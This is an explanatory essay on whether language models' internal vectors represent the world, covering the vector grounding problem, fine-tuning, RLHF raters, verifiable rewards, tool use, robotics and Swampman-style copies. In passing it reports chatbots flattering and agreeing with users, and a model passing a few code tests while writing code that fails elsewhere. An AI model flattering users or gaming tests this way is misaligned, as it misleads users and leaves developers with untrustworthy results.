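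### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could look up any word but would find only more Chinese words. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves if they were connected only to other symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the puzzle is much the same, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the vector grounding problem.

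"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five ways researchers use the word "grounding". In four of them, a word is connected to sensations and movements, to other words, to what the speakers in a conversation both take for granted, or to a database. These four connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how a representation comes to be about something in the world. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about.

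Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state is grounded in this way if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think text can satisfy the information condition. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model gets its information the same way, although it depends on people's words for everything.

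Fine-tuning can satisfy the condition about history. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by doing so. If raters reward accuracy, one of the model's ultimate functions is to produce true statements. States that help it do this survive fine-tuning because of the information they carry. A model can have this function without always performing it, so it can still make many mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to subjects on which the raters emphasized accuracy, so a model's vectors could represent the world on some subjects but not on others.

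More tentatively, they argue that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough, because there are far more ways to describe the world than facts to describe. With 200 countries and 100 ways to ask for a capital, a model that memorized every question would need 20,000 entries. If it stored each capital once and learned to recognize the 100 wordings, it would need only 300. Training therefore favours models that keep track of the facts the text describes.

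But the 200 stored entries could just as well be the cities that people name as capitals. Storing each answer once saves the same space whether the answer is about Poland or about what people write. The argument works better for Othello, where the legal moves don't depend on what anyone writes.

### A part can have a different job from the whole

Knowing a model's task isn't enough to tell us what its parts represent. In Williams's example of a text predictor that imitates someone bad at geography, one part retrieves the real capital and a later part changes it to a wrong answer. The model's task is to predict text, but the first part does its job better the more closely its output matches the real capitals.

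A model fine-tuned to give true answers could have a part that helps by matching what people write, even when what they write is false. Suppose one part retrieves what people usually write about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, which is "yes", and a later part recognizes the popular myth and changes the answer to "no". If a researcher made the first part produce "no", the later part might change it to "yes", and the model would give the wrong answer.

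So Williams recommends the same kind of test for a fine-tuned model as for Canberra and Sydney, but with success measured by whether the model's answers are true and appropriate, not by how well it predicts text. Williams notes that researchers could reach different conclusions about which match a model relies on, depending on which standard they use.

Suppose, for example, that Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but people still write "Warsaw" 95% of the time and "Kraków" 5% of the time, and a model gives the words those probabilities. Researchers then change the relation between the model's vectors for Poland and its capital so that the two words become equally likely.

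| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss when predicting what people write | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Probability of a true answer | 5% | 50% |

A lower loss is better, so the change makes the model worse at predicting text and better at giving true answers. If two models had the same vectors, but one had the task of predicting text and the other of giving true answers, the evidence would favour a match with text in the first model and with the world in the second.

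Shea's word "unmediated" helps explain why a change of task can change the content. Suppose the relation between two vectors matches both Poland's real capital and the city people name as its capital. If the model's task is to predict text, the match with the real capital explains its success only if we assume that people usually write the truth. If its task is to give true answers, we need that assumption to explain its success by the match with what people write.

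On Shea's account, a new task could change what a relation between vectors represents, even if fine-tuning left the vectors and the processing unchanged. But the relation gains new content only if it helps explain why the model succeeds at the new task, so a relation that survives fine-tuning only because nothing ever depended on it doesn't gain any.

### Is fine-tuning too small a change?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that either stage of training gives a model's states this kind of content. A model could learn to predict text in an elaborate made-up language whose words refer to nothing. That model would do the same job as one trained on English, so Grindrod thinks that predicting text can't connect a model to the world.

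Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if a "relatively marginal" procedure such as fine-tuning determined whether a model's text is meaningful. GPT-3 could write impressive text before any fine-tuning, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Abilities like these may be why we wonder whether models produce meaningful text, and they come mostly from pre-training.

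Grindrod therefore suggests looking at how words get their meanings, instead of how thoughts do. People already use "Warsaw" as a name for a city, and a model that takes part in this practice may also use it to name the city. This could be true of a purely pre-trained model. But this approach explains what a model's printed words mean, and a model could print a meaningful word without any internal vector that represents Warsaw.

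The objection that fine-tuning is marginal is weaker against a theory based on history. The objection is about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training, while the theory is about what made an answer count as a success. A short period of training could change what counts as a success without adding much ability. Fine-tuning has also become more and more central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière write, looking back in 2026.

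Still, Grindrod is right that fine-tuned models inherit a great deal from pre-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that pre-trained models, also known as base models, refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models made from them. In two of the three base models, many of the refusals looked surprisingly like a chatbot's. Fine-tuning seems to have made an existing response more common.

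These were small models, and similar refusals don't prove that the same vectors produce them. Some evidence about the vectors comes from several open models, in which the direction that separates true statements from false ones changes little during fine-tuning, although the direction for refusing a request changes more. Changes also tend to be smaller in early layers, as Hao and colleagues found in 2019 when they fine-tuned BERT.

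Fine-tuning seems mostly to change how a model uses vectors it already has, at least in the models researchers have compared. There is little evidence on the newest models, which go through much longer fine-tuning that could well create new vectors.

On a function-based theory, the content of the vehicles can change even if the vehicles stay mostly the same. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly, and the feathers on birds' wings acquired the function of flight without having to evolve from scratch. In the same way, pre-training could create a relation between "Poland" and "Warsaw" because it helps predict text, and fine-tuning could then preserve it because it helps the model give true answers. The relation might then represent which city is the capital as well as what people write, or its content might be indeterminate between the two.

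### Facts or approval?

A reward model is trained only on answers and the preferences of people who read them, so it has no direct access to the things the answers describe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to look for, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that RLHF depends on the raters for its connection to the world.

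Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and developers then ask raters to compare "Warsaw" with "Kraków" as the answer to a question about the capital. Nine out of ten raters might prefer "Kraków" if they look up the answer, but "Warsaw" if they rely on memory. The difference in reward would be about 2.2 in both cases, but it would push the model in opposite directions. If the raters rely on memory, fine-tuning would make the model more confident of a false answer.

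The model's task may be more than winning approval, depending on why the raters approve. The location of the capital affects what the raters believe, which affects their rankings, then the reward model and finally the language model. A rat also learns through an internal reward signal, but we don't usually say that its task is to produce the signal. Rats evolved that signal because it usually accompanies things they need, such as food. The reward model has a somewhat similar history, since developers trained it on rankings by people they had asked to value the truth.

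The strength of this argument depends on the subject. Raters can easily check a country's capital, so their approval probably depends on the facts. On an obscure medical question, they may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident or agrees with what they already think. Training would then favour such answers, largely regardless of whether they were true. Chatbots do tend to flatter their users and agree with them, as you would expect if raters sometimes approve of answers for reasons other than truth.

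To find out what a particular model relies on, researchers could look for questions that the raters usually got wrong. They could then change a relation between the model's vectors to match the facts more closely, and separately to match the raters' beliefs. If matching the facts made the model's answers truer but lowered their reward, the experiment would at least separate the two standards. To decide which standard sets the task, we would still need to know what the raters were responding to throughout training.

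In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of text that its makers consider appropriate, and doesn't directly represent the world. Ruyant compares a whole model to a map or a scientific model, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to use it to get around Brussels, because norms of appropriate use determine what a map represents. On this view, when a language model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", it represents the English word, not a kind of astronomical object.

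On this view, makers start to define the class before fine-tuning. They remove insults and sexual language from the training data and filter for quality by comparing texts with trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning adds more specific norms, such as following instructions and being helpful. Ruyant concludes that a false answer isn't a defect, because makers don't design models to meet standards of accuracy about the world.

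Ruyant asks what a whole model represents to its users, so the answer doesn't settle what the vectors inside it represent. It does bear on the model's task, though. If that task is to produce appropriate text, truth matters when it is one of the norms for what counts as appropriate. If Poland moved its capital, "Warsaw" would stop being an appropriate answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" for a model whose makers want true answers, even if none of them had noticed the move. For a model whose makers want whatever an encyclopedia would say, the answer would become inappropriate only when the encyclopedia changed.

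The filtering also makes pre-training less neutral than it appears. If developers choose texts partly because they are reliable, truth helps determine what the model learns to predict. The influence is indirect, because training still rewards the model for matching each text it sees, including the mistakes.

Developers avoid some of these problems when they train models on questions with checkable answers. A program might check the model's answer to a math problem against the correct one, or run code the model has written. The reward then doesn't depend on whether a person likes the answer.

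Fine-tuning with a program that checks answers could help settle whether the number circles in language models represent sums or only the numerals that people usually write. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes, which are more common with harder sums. The checking program rewards only the correct sum. If a model's number circles help it earn this reward, their match with addition directly explains its success.

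Even then, the rewarded behavior can differ from what developers want. If a program checks code with only a few tests, a model can succeed by writing code that passes those tests and fails on every other input. Training would then have shaped the model for the task of passing tests rather than the task of writing code that works.

### Tools, images and robots

Many chatbots can now search the web. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, such a chatbot might answer "Kraków" as soon as one reliable page reported the move, although its weights alone would still make "Warsaw" the likelier answer. The model gets the new capital's name from the page, and attention heads carry it to the position where the model answers, so it is unclear which part of the system represents the capital.

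Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this open but suggest that different parts of such a system may get their contents from different histories. The vector for "Kraków" may have its content because fine-tuning rewarded the model for reporting what it found. If fine-tuning also rewarded the model for searching when its stored answer might be out of date, another vector might represent that a search is needed. A file in which the model saves notes differs from both vectors because its words already have their ordinary English meanings.

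Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model images is not enough to make it represent the world. They imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything that millions of people see, hear, feel and do throughout their lives. A network then learns to predict each recording from one moment to the next. It has much richer information than a language model, but its task is still to continue recordings of other people's experience. By the same reasoning, a model that receives photographs might represent only patterns of pixels unless its training task depended on the things in the photographs.

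Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily change what the model represents. In SayCan, a language model breaks down a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into simple steps, and a separate controller moves a robot to carry them out. Developers don't retrain the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

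They see more promise in models whose training links images and words to movements, such as RT-2 and Google's more recent Gemini Robotics. Training can preserve a vector in one of these models because the vector helps the robot pick up a sponge. But if training only teaches the model to copy recorded movements, we can again ask whether its task is to move the sponge or to match the recording. Feedback on whether the sponge moved would make the task clearer.

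### The same weights with a different past

If history determines a model's task, two models with identical weights could have different contents. This is a version of the problem of Swampman, the accidental copy of a person. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts the odd result that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. The states could acquire it as Swampman interacted with the world and learned from feedback.

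Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a fine-tuned chatbot. Even for the smallest GPT-2, with 16 bits per weight, this would be about as likely as tossing heads two billion times in a row. The accidental chatbot would answer every question as the original does. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its vectors would represent nothing, because no process selected them for the information they carry.

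Unlike Swampman, the accidental chatbot might never acquire any content, because developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. But if a prompt gives a model the names of several colours and the numbers that specify them, the model can often work out the numbers for a new colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this counts as learning and can give a model a temporary task. If they are right, the accidental chatbot might acquire some content during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ended.

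Ordinary copies of a chatbot share the original's history. When a company copies the chatbot's weights to thousands of computers, each copy has those weights because training gave them to the original, much as a chick inherits instincts that evolution shaped in its ancestors.

Selection can also give a model a new history without changing its weights. Suppose a company pre-trains ten models, tests their answers to factual questions and releases only the most accurate one. Another company happens to have a model with the same weights and releases it without testing its answers. The first company has selected its model for true answers, so that model might have a task function that the other lacks. Companies routinely test models before releasing them, so selection also makes it harder to find a purely pre-trained model whose only task is to predict text.

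Many people will find it hard to believe that two identical files could differ in what their vectors represent. Harding's approach avoids this result by letting researchers specify the task. If the task is to name capitals, vectors in the original chatbot and the accidental one can represent the same things. The drawback is that the content then depends on who is studying the model.

Williams uses a model's training to determine its task. This doesn't change our predictions about the two chatbots, because every intervention would have the same effect on both, but it does change how we explain their success. The original chatbot gets so many capitals right because training favoured states that helped it do so, while the accidental chatbot's correct answers would be an enormous coincidence.
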